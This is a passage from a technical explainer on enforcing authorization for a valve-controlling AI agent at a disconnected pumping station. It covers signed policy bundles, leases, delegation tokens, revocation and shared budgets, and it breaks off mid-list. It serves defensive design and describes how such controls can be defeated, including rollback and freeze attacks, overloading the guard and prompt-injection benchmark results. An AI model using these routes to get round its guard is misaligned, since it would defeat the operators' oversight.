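| Slow facts | The guard refreshes copies in the background | A decision can use a fact that has just changed |
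| Forced log writes | The guard writes records in batches after the valve moves | A power cut can erase the record of movements that happened |
| Full evaluation | The guard approves a range of movements once | Other rules don't run again until the approval ends |

Storing earlier answers is another option. According to Fatmi, a stored answer is valid only while the policy version and the relevant state stay the same. The answer "Valve 2 may open to 40 percent" therefore stays valid until someone changes the policy or turns the lockout switch. An answer about `order_part` expires at the next order, because the order changes both the budget and the daily count.

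*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that attackers can exploit each of the obvious shortcuts: skipping checks on low-stakes calls, reusing earlier decisions without rechecking the context, and checking calls in batches. It suggests a fast path for calls already known to be good and a slow path for everything else. The code that sorts the calls then becomes a target, and an attacker could also overload the slow path by sending many borderline calls.

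The station can sort requests simply. The guard makes one full decision, which approves corrections to valve 2 between 0 and 60 percent for ten minutes. For each correction inside the loop, it compares the opening with 60 and reads the lockout switch directly, so the technician loses no protection. Any other request, including every order, gets the full check. If the operators add a rule about valves, though, the guard might not apply it for up to ten minutes.

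The remaining check fits comfortably within the station's 20 ms cycle. In *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a round trip to a separate local process on a workstation had a median time of 0.053 ms and a 99th percentile of 0.2 ms. Even if the station's computer were ten times slower, 99 percent of checks would take at most 2 ms, a tenth of the cycle.

If the guard writes log records to disk once a second, a power cut can erase up to 50 corrections. *Stop Means Stop* also tested group commit, in which several requests share one forced write and each waits for it to finish. This keeps every record, but it raised the median latency to between 7 and 11 ms, about half the cycle. For small corrections within an approved range, losing one second of detail is probably acceptable, provided the guard first forces the approval to disk.

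A control loop has to meet its deadline nearly every time, so the median delay isn't enough to judge it by. *AID-Guard* (2026) tested a small database that stores an agent's permissions. When the number of writers increased from one to eight, the median delay stayed near 0.58 ms, but the 99th percentile rose from 0.7 to 105 ms. If 1% of the valve loop's 4.3 million daily corrections were delayed by at least 105 ms, about 43,000 corrections a day would each miss at least five cycles.

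### A measuring procedure

The developers should time the check on the station's own computer, with the model loaded in memory. They can record one day's tool calls, including denied ones, and replay them with dummy tools, so that no valve moves when the policy is off. Four versions of the same replay separate the main costs:

| Run | Policy | Log | What the difference from the run above measures |
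|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | Off | (baseline) |
| B | On | Off | Gathering facts and evaluating rules |
| C | On | On, without waiting for the disk | Building the record |
| D | On | On, with forced writes | Waiting for the disk |

1. **Pair the runs.** The test program sends each call through all four versions in random order, so that a computer that slowly heats up doesn't favour one of them. Zhou did this with two versions, 200 pairs and 10 discarded warm-up calls.
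2. **Time the whole wait.** The clock should start when the agent sends the call and stop when the answer returns. Palumbo and colleagues report time inside the monitor separately from the time the agent experiences, which also includes transport and processing the response.
3. **Separate cold from warm.** A cold call is the first one after a restart, when the guard still has to load its policy. The developers should restart the guard perhaps 30 times and report those first calls on their own.
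4. **Report the median, the 99th percentile and the number of calls.** With 200 calls, the 99th percentile depends on the two or three slowest, so a full day's 2,000 are better. In *AgentWall* (2026), the 95th percentile and the maximum are both 0.745 ms, the time of the first test listed, so the percentile adds no information. To add up the parts, the developers need means, because medians of separate parts don't generally sum to the median of the whole.
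5. **Repeat with a full log.** In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, some checks searched the entire log and slowed as it grew. The station should therefore test with an empty log and with the 28,000 entries it would hold after a 14-day outage.
6. **Count failures separately.** *ARACDE* (2026) tested a shared Cedar server that handled 1,000 requests a second with a 99th percentile below 15 ms. At 1,200 a second, the median passed one second. Above 1,400, a tenth of the requests failed and the median fell sharply, so the overloaded server looked faster than before.

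## Delivering policy updates to disconnected devices

Suppose an inspection shows that valve 2 is wearing out, and the operators lower the limit in R2 from 60 percent to 40. The guard will keep allowing 60 percent until the new policy reaches the station. The operators send the new rule in a policy bundle, a versioned package of rules and data. The bundle may arrive on a technician's memory stick during an outage, so the station must be able to verify it without outside help. In this example, the policy in force is bundle 41 and its replacement is bundle 42.

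### From an edited rule to an active one

A bundle goes through seven steps:

1. **Build.** The operators pack the rules, the schema and the parts catalogue into one file.
2. **Test.** They replay recorded tool calls through both policies and examine every decision that changed.
3. **Sign.** They sign the file with a private key that never leaves their premises.
4. **Carry.** The file travels over the network or on removable media.
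5. **Verify.** The station checks the signature and the contents.
6. **Activate.** The guard switches to the new policy in a single step.
7. **Store.** The station keeps a copy on disk, so that it can restart without a network.

Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* documents a working version of this process. OPA uses Rego, but the station can copy the scheme for its Cedar rules. OPA's build command produces a bundle, a compressed archive with a manifest that describes its contents. Each device polls a server for updates, every 10 to 20 seconds in the sample configuration. The request identifies the last bundle the device activated, so the server can reply "not modified" when nothing has changed.

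OPA stores bundles on disk only if the operator sets `persist` to true. It then tries to load the stored bundle at startup, so a power cut during a network outage doesn't leave the engine without a policy. By default, OPA saves the bundle in a folder under its working directory. The station's operators should check that the agent's account can't write to that folder.

A signed bundle contains a file that lists every other file with its digest and carries a signature over the list. OPA verifies the signature with a public key from its configuration, confirms that the bundle holds exactly the listed files, and checks each file against its digest. If any check fails, OPA keeps the old bundle and reports the failure in its log and through its status interface. OPA still accepts the digest algorithms MD5 and SHA-1, which have known weaknesses, so operators should specify SHA-256.

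The station holds only the public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. OpenAI's Codex protects its stored copy of an organisation's rules less strictly than an unattended station requires. Its *cloud-requirements* component (2026) signs the copy with a key compiled into the program. The signature is meant to stop only unsophisticated tampering, since a determined user could compile Codex without the checks.

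OPA also offers delta bundles, which send only changes to the data and so could help on a slow link. But OPA can't verify signatures on them and doesn't store them on disk, so a restart would bring back older data. An empty list of changes deletes all the data. The station's policy is small enough to send in full every time.

### What a signature without a date permits

A signer can record the time of signing in an OPA bundle, but OPA's documentation describes this field as "unused for verification even if present in payload." OPA therefore can't distinguish an old bundle from a new one. If an attacker takes over the download server after the station has installed bundle 42 and puts bundle 41 back, OPA activates bundle 41 because its signature is genuine and every digest matches. The policy then allows valve 2 to open to 60 percent again. This is a rollback attack, and it doesn't require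 a stolen key. The attacker can use any bundle the operators ever signed with the same key, including a test release that allowed everything.

The attacker can also mount a freeze attack by leaving bundle 41 in place and answering every request with "not modified". An encrypted connection protects against tampering with the link, but not against a compromised server or a memory stick with an old file on it.

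The manifest's revision label doesn't show which bundle is newer, because it is free text, often a software commit identifier. Operators could make devices reject old bundles by changing the public key on them, but they would need a second secure channel for each key change. It is simpler to require a number that increases with every release. Developers can add their own verification code to OPA, but they have to build an extended version of it.

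The station could instead run a small updater under a third account. The updater can reach the network and write to the policy folder, but it can't operate the tools. It checks each bundle before the guard reads it, so the same checks work for Rego, Cedar or any other policy language.

### Failed updates that nobody notices

A device that keeps its old policy after a failed update still works, so the failure is easy to miss. Cerbos's embedded client polls every 60 seconds by default, keeps the previous bundle if an update fails, and reports nothing unless the developer supplies an `onUpdate` function to receive the error. The operators could wrongly believe for months that the station enforces the 40 percent limit. The updater should therefore record every rejected bundle, and the station should send its active bundle's number whenever it contacts the operators.

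The Cerbos client can also download a bundle and activate it later, which the station could use to avoid changing the rules while a valve is moving. However, after a restart, the client's first permission check waits for a download, so a program that restarts during an outage needs a stored copy from somewhere else.

Coding agents have the same problem at startup. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, Claude Code normally fetches an organisation's settings at startup and then hourly, and it uses a stored copy if the network fails. On a machine that has never received the settings, it normally starts without them and shows a warning. A strict option makes it exit unless it can fetch fresh settings. The normal behaviour would let a newly installed station run without rules, and the strict option would stop the agent at the first restart during an outage. The station should start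 from its stored bundle, or deny every call if it has none.

If some delivered settings are invalid, Claude Code usually drops those and applies the rest, with stricter values for certain settings. For a policy like the station's, dropping a faulty `forbid` rule would widen the agent's permissions, so the updater should reject the whole bundle. Claude Code also doesn't apply stored proxy and certificate settings until the server has confirmed them, because an outdated setting could redirect the request that would replace it. The updater should likewise keep its server address and trusted keys outside the bundle, so that a bad bundle can't prevent it from installing a corrected one.

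### Nine attacks on a Raspberry Pi

In October 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested how much protection a signature gives on its own. They presented nine invalid packages to a Raspberry Pi 5. One verifier checked only the digests and whether any trusted key had signed the package. A stricter one also required a higher sequence number, an expiry date in the future, an unrevoked key, and compatibility with the software on the device.

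| Package | Signature and digests only | With the added checks |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired | Accepted | Rejected |
| Built for different software | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key but labelled with the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
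| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Contents changed after signing | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |

For a valid package, the stricter verifier took a median of 4.55 ms and the simple one took 4.53 ms. This difference is far too small to justify leaving out the added checks.

The packages were knowledge packs, which contain text passages and a search index that a model consults when it answers questions. Most of the result should still apply to policy bundles, because digests, keys and sequence numbers work the same way whatever the file contains. For this reason, The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, does not interpret the contents of the files it distributes. The time should also apply, because the policy is a smaller file.

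In the experiment, the compatibility check compared the model that built the search index with the one on the device. For a policy bundle, it should instead check that the policy matches the requests that the hook sends. If a new version of the guard renamed `opening_pct` to `opening`, R2 would produce an error and the agent could no longer move any valve. OPA's manifest records the version of the Rego language but not the format of the requests, so the operators should add the format themselves. They could also include ten sample requests with the expected answers in the bundle, and have the updater run them before activation.

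The experiment covered nine chosen attacks, so six out of nine is not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. The stricter verifier also failed at first, because it accepted a signature from any trusted key but checked revocation only for the key named in the package. An attacker could sign a package with the revoked key and name the current key in it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw in review, corrected it and repeated all the tests. The updater should likewise check the signature with only the named key.

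They left several assumptions untested, including that an attacker can't reset the stored sequence number, that the device activates the same bytes it verified, and that a power cut does no damage halfway through. The station's updater can meet the last two by working in this order:

1. Copy the bundle into a folder that only the updater can write to.
2. Verify the copy.
3. Force the copy to disk, then make it active by renaming one file.
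4. Record the new sequence number.

If the power fails between the last two steps, the recorded number will still be 41 even though bundle 42 is active. At startup, the updater should therefore use the higher of the recorded number and the active bundle's number. As with the order count, an intruder could reset the recorded number by restoring an old copy of the disk. Preventing that would require a counter in separate hardware.

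### Why a signed bundle can still be wrong

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also made a tenth package containing false information. They took 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, wrote five misleading passages for each, and signed the package with the current key. Both verifiers accepted it, and the model then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15, and got the last one wrong in another way.

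No cryptographic check could have caught this, because a signature shows only who approved the bytes and that nobody has changed them since. Suppose an operator types `<= 400` instead of `<= 40` in R2 and signs the bundle. The bundle is new, unexpired and compatible, but it removes the valve limit. A bad rule in a decision engine would probably do more harm than the bad passages did in the model, because the model sometimes declined to answer, while the engine applies the rule every time.

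An attacker can get a bad bundle signed without stealing a key. In *RFC 9124*, an information model for firmware updates published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz describe malware on a developer's computer that alters files just before signing. Keeping the key in special hardware doesn't prevent this if a compromised computer can use the hardware to sign. For devices that perform critical functions, *RFC 9124* recommends preparing updates on an isolated computer.

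The operators have an advantage over publishers of text collections because one person can read five rules in a few minutes. A second person should independently build the bundle from the reviewed rules, compare the digests and add another signature. OPA currently supports only one signature per bundle, so the updater would have to check for the second. Using AWS's Cedar analysis to compare the old and new policies would also catch the `<= 400` error. OPA's own test and evaluation commands don't verify signatures, so a successful test on a laptop doesn't show that the station will accept the bundle.

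### The Update Framework and the IETF manifest

Both designs for software updates predate this use, and their defences match the added checks closely:

| Problem | The Update Framework | IETF firmware manifest |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker brings back an old version | Version numbers may never fall | Required sequence number that only rises |
| An attacker withholds new versions | Signed statements that expire and need regular renewal | Optional expiry date, for devices with a secure clock |
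| A thief steals a signing key | Separate keys for separate jobs, with several signatures where needed | Replaceable signing keys under a more permanent one |
| The package is for another device | The client asks for a named file and checks its digest | Identifiers for the vendor and type of device |

The Update Framework divides signing among four roles. The root role signs the list of keys that clients should trust. The targets role signs the digests and sizes of the update files. The snapshot role signs a list of current metadata versions, which stops an attacker from combining metadata files that were never current at the same time. The timestamp role signs a short statement that identifies the newest snapshot.

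Operators should keep the first three roles' keys offline. A server renews the timestamp automatically, so the timestamp key has to stay online, where it is easier to steal. But someone with only that key can't add a rule to the station's policy and could at worst keep the station on an old policy.

The division also helps a station that has missed a change of keys. Each new root file must carry enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. If the operators changed keys twice during an outage, the station checks the first new root file with the keys it already has, then uses that file to check the second. The operators must therefore keep all intermediate root files available and include them on any memory stick.

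Sequence numbers alone don't fully protect devices that have been offline, as Moran and colleagues point out. Suppose bundle 42 reached the server with the `<= 400` error, and the operators replaced it with bundle 43 while the station was cut off with bundle 41. An attacker can then offer the station bundle 42, which it will accept because 42 is newer than 41. An expiry date limits how long this attack works. If a technician is on site, the station can also display the bundle's date and ask for confirmation.

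### When the bundle expires during an outage

In The Update Framework, a client that finds expired metadata stops the update and reports a possible freeze attack, and the application decides what to do about the software already installed. The station's active policy bundle must also expire, because otherwise an attacker who blocks updates could keep the old policy in force forever.

The policy's lifetime has to cover the longest outage plus the interval between renewals. If the operators renew the signature once a week, the station's copy may already be seven days old when a 14-day outage begins, so it needs a lifetime of 21 days. With daily renewal, 15 days would be enough. A shorter lifetime would limit freeze attacks more tightly, but the policy would then expire during ordinary outages. The station can't distinguish a broken link from an attacker who blocks every message, so a policy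 that lasts through a 14-day outage also lets an attacker keep the station on an old version for 14 days.

*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls regular renewal "by far the most controversial part" of The Update Framework because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. Renewal also creates a shared point of failure, since the policies at all three stations would eventually expire if the signing server broke down and nobody noticed. With a 21-day lifetime, the operators would have at least two weeks to notice, so I think renewal is worthwhile here.

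The next decision is what the agent may do after expiry. OpenAI documents that if Codex's stored copy of an organisation's rules has expired and it can't fetch a new one, it continues without that layer of rules. At the station, an attacker could then remove the policy by cutting the link for three weeks. Denying everything isn't ideal either, because the same attacker could stop the agent from even reading a sensor. A small fallback policy avoids both:

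| Tool | After expiry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `read_sensor` | Allowed | An outdated rule about reading does little harm |
| `write_report` | Allowed | The operators will need the record |
| `adjust_valve` | Allowed up to 30 percent, if no technician has locked the valve | A valve that nobody can adjust may also cause damage |
| `order_part` | Denied | A late part usually costs less than a wrong order |

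The operators should install this fallback along with the guard and give it no expiry date. Moran and colleagues also recommend no expiry date for the last firmware a device will receive. The 30 percent is only an example, and an engineer would have to choose a range that is safe at this station. Leases allow finer control than one expiry date for the whole bundle because they let single permissions lapse at different times.

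The updater still needs an expired bundle's version number to recognize older bundles. If it deleted bundle 42 without keeping its number, it might accept an older bundle with a later expiry date. VMware describes a test for this in The Update Framework's reference implementation. The test lets a signed timestamp expire, publishes a new one, and confirms that the client still compares the two version numbers.

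### A clock that nobody can check

A device needs a correct clock to enforce an expiry date. A small computer without a backup battery can restart with the wrong date after a power cut. If its clock is behind, it may keep accepting an expired bundle, and if the clock is ahead, it may reject a bundle that is still valid. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that a device with no trusted time source can still use sequence numbers to reject older bundles, but can't use them to detect that someone is withholding newer ones.

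Moran and colleagues define a secure local clock mainly as one that never runs backwards, even across power cuts and updates. The station's updater can approximate one using the signing time that OPA ignores, because the present can't be earlier than the newest valid signature. The updater starts from that signature's time, adds the hours the computer has been running since, and saves the total every few minutes. It should not save the ordinary clock's reading, because one false jump to 2036 would make every later bundle look expired.

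This estimate leaves out the time when the computer is switched off. If the power fails for three days, the bundle expires three days late, but an attacker gains no extra working time because the agent makes no tool calls during those days. The operators could also let the bundle expire after a set number of calls, which requires no clock. At 2,000 calls a day, 21 days is 42,000 calls. An agent that makes fewer calls a day would take longer to reach that number, so a limit in calls works best alongside a limit in running hours.

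A smaller problem is that a statement can expire during a download over a slow connection. The Update Framework avoids this by recording the time once at the start of an update and using it for every expiry check.

### Undoing a bad release

Suppose bundle 42 limits valve 2 to 4 percent instead of 40, and the pumps can no longer keep up the pressure. The operators can fix this by publishing the content of bundle 41 again as bundle 43, with a new signature and expiry date. They can't reinstall bundle 41 itself. The station correctly rejects it as a rollback, because it can't distinguish a deliberate reversal by the operators from an attack.

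A correction to bundle 42 should change only what was wrong. If bundle 42 also removed a technician who had left the company, restoring all of bundle 41 would give that person access again. Bundle 41's limit is also too high in this case, at 60 percent, because the worn valve needs a limit of 40 percent.

Automatic fallback on the device would be faster. The IETF's *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (2026), a draft format based on RFC 9124, lets a device return to the next most recent valid version if the latest one fails, for example by crashing. The draft also warns that this doesn't suit every application. At the station, an attacker who could make bundle 42 crash, perhaps by filling the memory, would restore the looser valve limit. The fallback policy for expired bundles is safer because its limits are stricter than those of any normal release.

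If bundle 42 reaches the station just before an outage, the operators may have to wait 14 days to deliver bundle 43. They can reduce this risk by sending each release first to a station they can easily visit, and to the others a few days later. Urgent restrictions may justify skipping the delay, because a policy that is too strict usually does less harm than one that is too loose.

A thief with a signing key could also exploit the rising numbers by publishing a bundle numbered 999,999,999. The station would then reject every genuine release as too old. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, its clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot data when the root role replaces the keys for those roles. The station's updater can recover in a similar way by starting a new count for each new signing key. After the reset, the station still rejects old bundles because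 it no longer trusts the key that signed them.

### Updates on a memory stick

During a long outage, the quickest route for an update may be a technician's pocket. The IETF draft suggests combining an update into a single file for removable media. The station's file would hold the bundle, the latest timestamp and any root files the station has missed. The updater should check it as strictly as a download, with four additional precautions:

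1. **Read one file.** The updater looks for a fixed file name, refuses anything above a set size and ignores the rest of the stick.
2. **Copy before checking.** A malicious stick could return different contents the second time the station reads it. Checking a copy on the station's own disk prevents this.
3. **Show the details.** The station displays the bundle's number, signing date and expiry date. The technician compares them with a work order that the operators sent separately.
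4. **Bring back a receipt.** The technician takes away a signed note of which bundle is now active, so the operators don't have to assume that the update worked.

The third step protects against someone who swaps the stick, but not against a dishonest technician. When the user may be the attacker, Moran and colleagues suggest an online confirmation, such as a trusted timestamp server, but this is impossible during an outage. A dishonest technician could therefore install any unexpired bundle newer than the current one, including one the operators have since withdrawn, but could not create a bundle or install an older one.

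OPA reads the public key for verifying downloaded bundles from its configuration file, but it needs a separate command-line option to get the key for bundles loaded from local files. If an operator forgets that option, OPA rejects signed bundles but accepts unsigned ones. A technician might then remove a bundle's signature to get it to load. The station avoids this if only the updater can write to the policy folder and the updater rejects all unsigned bundles.

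## Deciding with old information

A genuine, unexpired policy bundle can still lead the guard to wrong decisions, because the rules read facts that change while the station is offline. A technician whose key the station trusts may leave the company on the second day of an outage. The operators may cancel the repair that an order was meant for, or another station may spend the money. The guard then applies the right rule to a wrong fact. Old policies and old facts need different remedies:

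| What is out of date | Example | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | R2 still allows 60 percent instead of 40 | The bundle's expiry date and the fallback policy |
| Who is employed | A former technician can still approve a repair | A permission that lapses unless the operators renew it |
| What has been spent | Three stations each see 3,000 euros | A share of the budget that only one station can spend |
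| What is approved | The guard sends an order for a cancelled repair | A new decision just before the order goes out |

### How long a revoked permission stays usable

If the operators revoke a permission during an outage, the revocation normally reaches the station only when the link returns. The permission can end sooner if it is a lease, which expires at a set time unless the operators' server renews it. The server renews leases automatically while the link works. The operators revoke a lease by stopping its renewal, which works even if no message reaches the station. A revoked lease therefore stays usable until the link returns or the lease expires, whichever comes first.

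Suppose one lease covers all four tools and has its full length left when the link fails for 14 days:

| | 24-hour lease | 14-day lease |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure if the operators revoke it as the link fails | 24 hours, or 2,000 calls | 14 days, or 28,000 calls |
| Exposure if they revoke it three days later | None, because the lease has lapsed | 11 days, or 22,000 calls |
| Work lost after the lease lapses | 13 days, or 26,000 calls | None |

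The agent loses those 13 days of work even if nobody revoked anything. It loses no work under either lease if the outage is shorter than a day, so the operators should check how long the link's past failures lasted before choosing a lease.

As with the policy bundle, operators have to allow for the interval between renewals. With hourly renewal, a 24-hour lease may have as little as 23 hours left when the link fails, so a lease that must last through a 14-day outage should run for 14 days and an hour.

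The operators can give each tool its own lease length. If `order_part` has a 24-hour lease and the other tools have 14-day leases, a 14-day outage prevents at most about 39 orders, and the agent can keep adjusting valves and writing reports. If ordering permission is revoked, the agent could still place six orders, three on each side of midnight.

### Credentials that work without their issuer

The guard can store leases for known agents. But if a technician arrives during an outage with a diagnostic agent on a laptop, the guard can't query headquarters for that agent's permissions. Several kinds of credential let the technician delegate some of their own permissions to the agent without contacting anyone.

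Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built such a credential from HMACs, which are digests that only someone with a secret key can compute. The service that issues a macaroon starts with its root key *K*. Each added restriction, or caveat, uses the previous digest as its key:

- s₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "valve = 2")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "opening ≤ 20")

The technician holds s₀, adds the two caveats and gives the laptop only s₂. The laptop can add more caveats but can't remove any, because it can't work backwards from s₂ to s₁. The service recomputes the chain from the root key *K* and checks that every caveat is true. This is fast and simple, but only a holder of the root key can verify a macaroon. The guard would need that key, and an intruder who copied it could create macaroons without any caveats.

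Biscuit tokens avoid this by using public-key signatures. The holder narrows a token by appending a block of restrictions written in a logic language based on Datalog. Any system with the issuer's public key can verify the result, so the guard could check a Biscuit token without being able to issue one.

Both macaroons and Biscuits are bearer tokens, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it. *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (2026), a survey from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes bearer tokens as dangerous for agents because they tend to end up in logs and in the text a model reads. It recommends binding each permission to a key and keeping the key in ordinary software outside the agent. In UCAN, a third design, each delegation names the key that may use it, so a stolen copy is useless without that key.

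### One delegation during an outage

With UCAN, the technician's visit could go as follows:

1. **The operators delegate to the technician.** Before the visit, they sign a delegation to the technician's key. It covers all valve commands, with openings up to 60 percent, and lasts 14 days.
2. **The technician delegates to the laptop.** At the station, with the link down, the technician's phone signs a narrower delegation to a key held by the laptop's software. In simplified form:

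```json
{
  "iss": "technician's key",
  "aud": "laptop's key",
  "sub": "operators' key",
  "cmd": "/valve/adjust",
  "pol": [["==", ".valve", 2], ["<=", ".opening_pct", 20]],
  "exp": "two hours from now"
}
```

3. **The laptop makes a request.** It signs a request to open valve 2 to 15 percent and attaches both delegations.
4. **The guard checks the chain.** It verifies every signature. It confirms that the receiver of each delegation (`aud`) issued the next step (`iss`), and that the chain begins with the operators' key (`sub`).
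5. **The guard checks the limits.** The request has to satisfy the conditions in both delegations. According to UCAN's delegation specification, the chain is valid only from its latest start date to its earliest expiry date, so here it lapses after two hours.
6. **The guard applies its own policy.** The station needs an extra `permit` rule for visiting agents, because R2 names only the maintenance agent. R4 applies to everyone, so a locked valve still stays where it is.

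Even if the technician wrote 80 percent in the second delegation, the operators' limit of 60 percent would still apply to the laptop.

### Why revocation still needs a message

If the operators dismiss the technician an hour after the link fails, the first delegation still has almost 14 days left, and every check in the list above succeeds. The technician can also sign new delegations until the first one expires.

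DIF compared what seven groups of authorization schemes need to connect to at each stage of a delegation. UCAN and a few others can grant and extend permissions offline, and nearly all can verify them offline if the device has stored the right keys. But all of them need a connection for revocation, and none defines how revocation should work when the network splits. The survey doesn't cover macaroons or Biscuit, but they have the same gap. Biscuit's documentation lists revocation as a non-goal because revocation requires state outside the token. A macaroon can require fresh proof from a revocation service, but the holder can't obtain that proof during an outage.

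The schemes also behave in opposite ways when they can't get revocation updates. KYA-OS, one of those in DIF's comparison, treats an unreachable revocation list as a revocation, so its permissions would stop working as soon as the link failed. UCAN's revocation specification rejects such fail-safe designs as unsuitable for a system that must keep working when the network splits. UCAN permissions continue until they expire, and the specification recommends expiry over revocation because an offline computer can check a date. For the station, a lease is a compromise between the two, and the operators choose its length.

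Carrying a revocation to an offline device can still shorten the time that a withdrawn permission keeps working. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed revocation that a device can verify offline. Another technician could bring it on a memory stick, since the dismissed one is unlikely to do so. UCAN's revocations are permanent, and it recommends that devices accept one even before they have seen the delegation it cancels. The operators would also have to find every delegation the dismissed technician holds. In UCAN's analogy, someone with two cinema tickets can still get in after the cinema cancels one.

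### Permissions for one call at a time

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a new permission for each tool call. The agent proposes a call and declares its purpose. A policy engine checks seven conditions, including whether sensitive arguments come from trusted sources and whether the agent already holds any permissions that this one requires. If all seven are met, the engine signs a token that covers one action on one resource in one session, with a lifetime and a maximum number of calls. A gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In the paper's banking example, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds, covers one transfer, and requires a valid permission to read the balance.

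The station could use such a prerequisite to prevent the agent from acting on an old pressure reading. `adjust_valve` would require a `read_sensor` token that hasn't expired. A token lifetime of 30 seconds would be too short, because the agent makes a call every 43 seconds on average. Five minutes would leave time for about seven calls.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, AgentCap reduced the success rate of attacks from 46 to 5 percent with GPT-4o and from 33 percent to zero with GPT-5.4. Completion of ordinary tasks fell by 3 and 7 percentage points, respectively. These figures come from a single run of each setting. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy didn't protect the argument the attacker changed. Issuing or checking a token took less than 0.2 ms.

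AgentCap can verify a token's signature without contacting the issuer, but it needs the gateway's current records to know whether the token has been revoked or used up. The guard could keep those records at the station and issue the tokens itself, but this would not reduce the exposure to a revocation made at headquarters. The guard would continue issuing 30-second tokens for 14 days because the agent would still be listed as authorized in its local information. When the operators can't deliver a revocation, the only protection is an authorization that expires unless they renew it.

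AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each denial or abnormal result. With the default settings, three in a row bring the score from 0.8 to 0.27, and the system then revokes all the agent's permissions. At the station, one faulty rule could cause three wrong denials and leave the agent without permissions for the rest of the outage, so a person on site should be able to reset the score.

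An agent can pass a token to a helper agent, but the helper's token can't last longer or allow more calls than the original. This rule compares each helper only with its parent, so by itself it doesn't prevent two helpers from each receiving the full remaining allowance. The three stations have the same problem with their parts budget.

### Three stations and one budget

If each station checks only the last known total, the three can spend 9,000 euros together. More frequent updates don't help, because all three can place their orders after the links fail. Giving each station 1,000 euros of its own keeps the total within 3,000. But if station 1 then needs a part that costs 1,800 euros, it can't buy it, even though the other two may have 2,000 euros they don't need.

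Zhu and Wang (2026) prove in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that no rule can let every disconnected agent safely use the whole of a shared budget. Suppose the stations have 180 euros left that aren't assigned to any one of them. While disconnected, station 1 can't tell whether station 2 has already spent the money. If station 1 may spend it when station 2 hasn't, it will also spend it when station 2 has, and the total will exceed the limit. A station can therefore safely spend offline only the money it received exclusively beforehand.

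Database researchers had developed the underlying method, called escrow, much earlier. A database reserves part of a quantity in advance so that several transactions can change it at the same time without crossing a limit. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) extends this method to copies of a database in different data centres. In its example, a counter starts at 40 and must stay at or above 10, so it can fall by 30. Each of three copies may subtract 10 without contacting the others. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) uses the same bounded counter to keep a health system's purchasing budget from going below zero.

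The bounded counter also lets one copy transfer unused units to another. A station's remaining money is its initial share, plus what it received, minus what it passed on and spent. Say station 2 passes 900 euros to station 1 over a local radio link that still works:

| Station | Initial share | Received | Passed on | Spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 1,800 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 100 |
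| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 820 |

Station 1 can now buy its part. The stations have spent 1,980 euros and have 1,020 left, which adds up to 3,000. Only station 2 can record what it spends or gives away, so its own ledger never shows a higher balance than it has. If the transfer message gets lost, neither station can use the 900 euros for a while, but they can't be spent twice because station 2 has already deducted them. Each ledger entry is a running total that only rises. When two stations compare ledgers, they keep the larger value of each entry, so a message that arrives twice changes nothing.

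If no stations can reach each other, the operators can only choose better shares. They could base the shares on past spending, or hold back some money for stations that are online. An order that can wait for the link doesn't need a local share. In *Provable Authority* (2026), a central ledger handles competing reservations one at a time, approving one and refusing the other for lack of funds.

An order with an unknown outcome is harder to account for. Suppose station 1 sends a 180-euro order and loses the connection before the supplier replies. If the guard waits an hour, returns the 180 euros to its balance and spends them on something else, the original order may still go through. Zhu and Wang's system keeps the money reserved after a timeout until it has authenticated proof that the order succeeded or had no effect. If no proof ever arrives, the system writes the money off permanently.

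The operators have to follow the same rule. Station 1's permission to order can lapse after 24 hours, but headquarters can't give station 1's 1,000 euros to station 2, because station 1 may have spent the money before then. Zhu and Wang tested their protocol on a small formal model and with simulated crashes, and it stayed within budget in every case they tried. Their proof assumes the software keeping the ledgers is trustworthy, so an intruder who took over the guard could still overspend.

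### Reopening a decision

The guard can also approve an order correctly but send it too late. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below 5,000 dollars without senior review. The agent approves a claim for 4,800 dollars, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars, so the approval no longer covers the case.

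Their controller prevents the payment by recording every input used in a decision: the facts, the approvals, the policy version and the approver's authority. When a new event changes one of these inputs, the controller marks the decision as stale and decides again. In the example, it holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. Changing the estimate back to 4,800 wouldn't restore the old approval, because the change remains in the record. Just before any payment, the controller checks again that the decision is current, and it accepts no new events between that check and the payment.

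Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases, in 15 of which a later event invalidated an approval. The controller found all 15. It held 14 actions in time and compensated for one that had already started. It also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for a system that decided only once. Bhadane and colleagues wrote both the cases and the rules, and they deliberately chose a comparison system that never checks again. The replay therefore shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not that it beats the ordinary policy check that the guard already makes just before each action.

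The method is most useful at the station for orders that wait in a queue. Suppose the guard approves a pump seal on day 2, and the order can go out only when the link returns on day 14. The guard should record the catalogue price, the budget share, the bundle number and the approval for the repair. When the link returns, it should work in this order:

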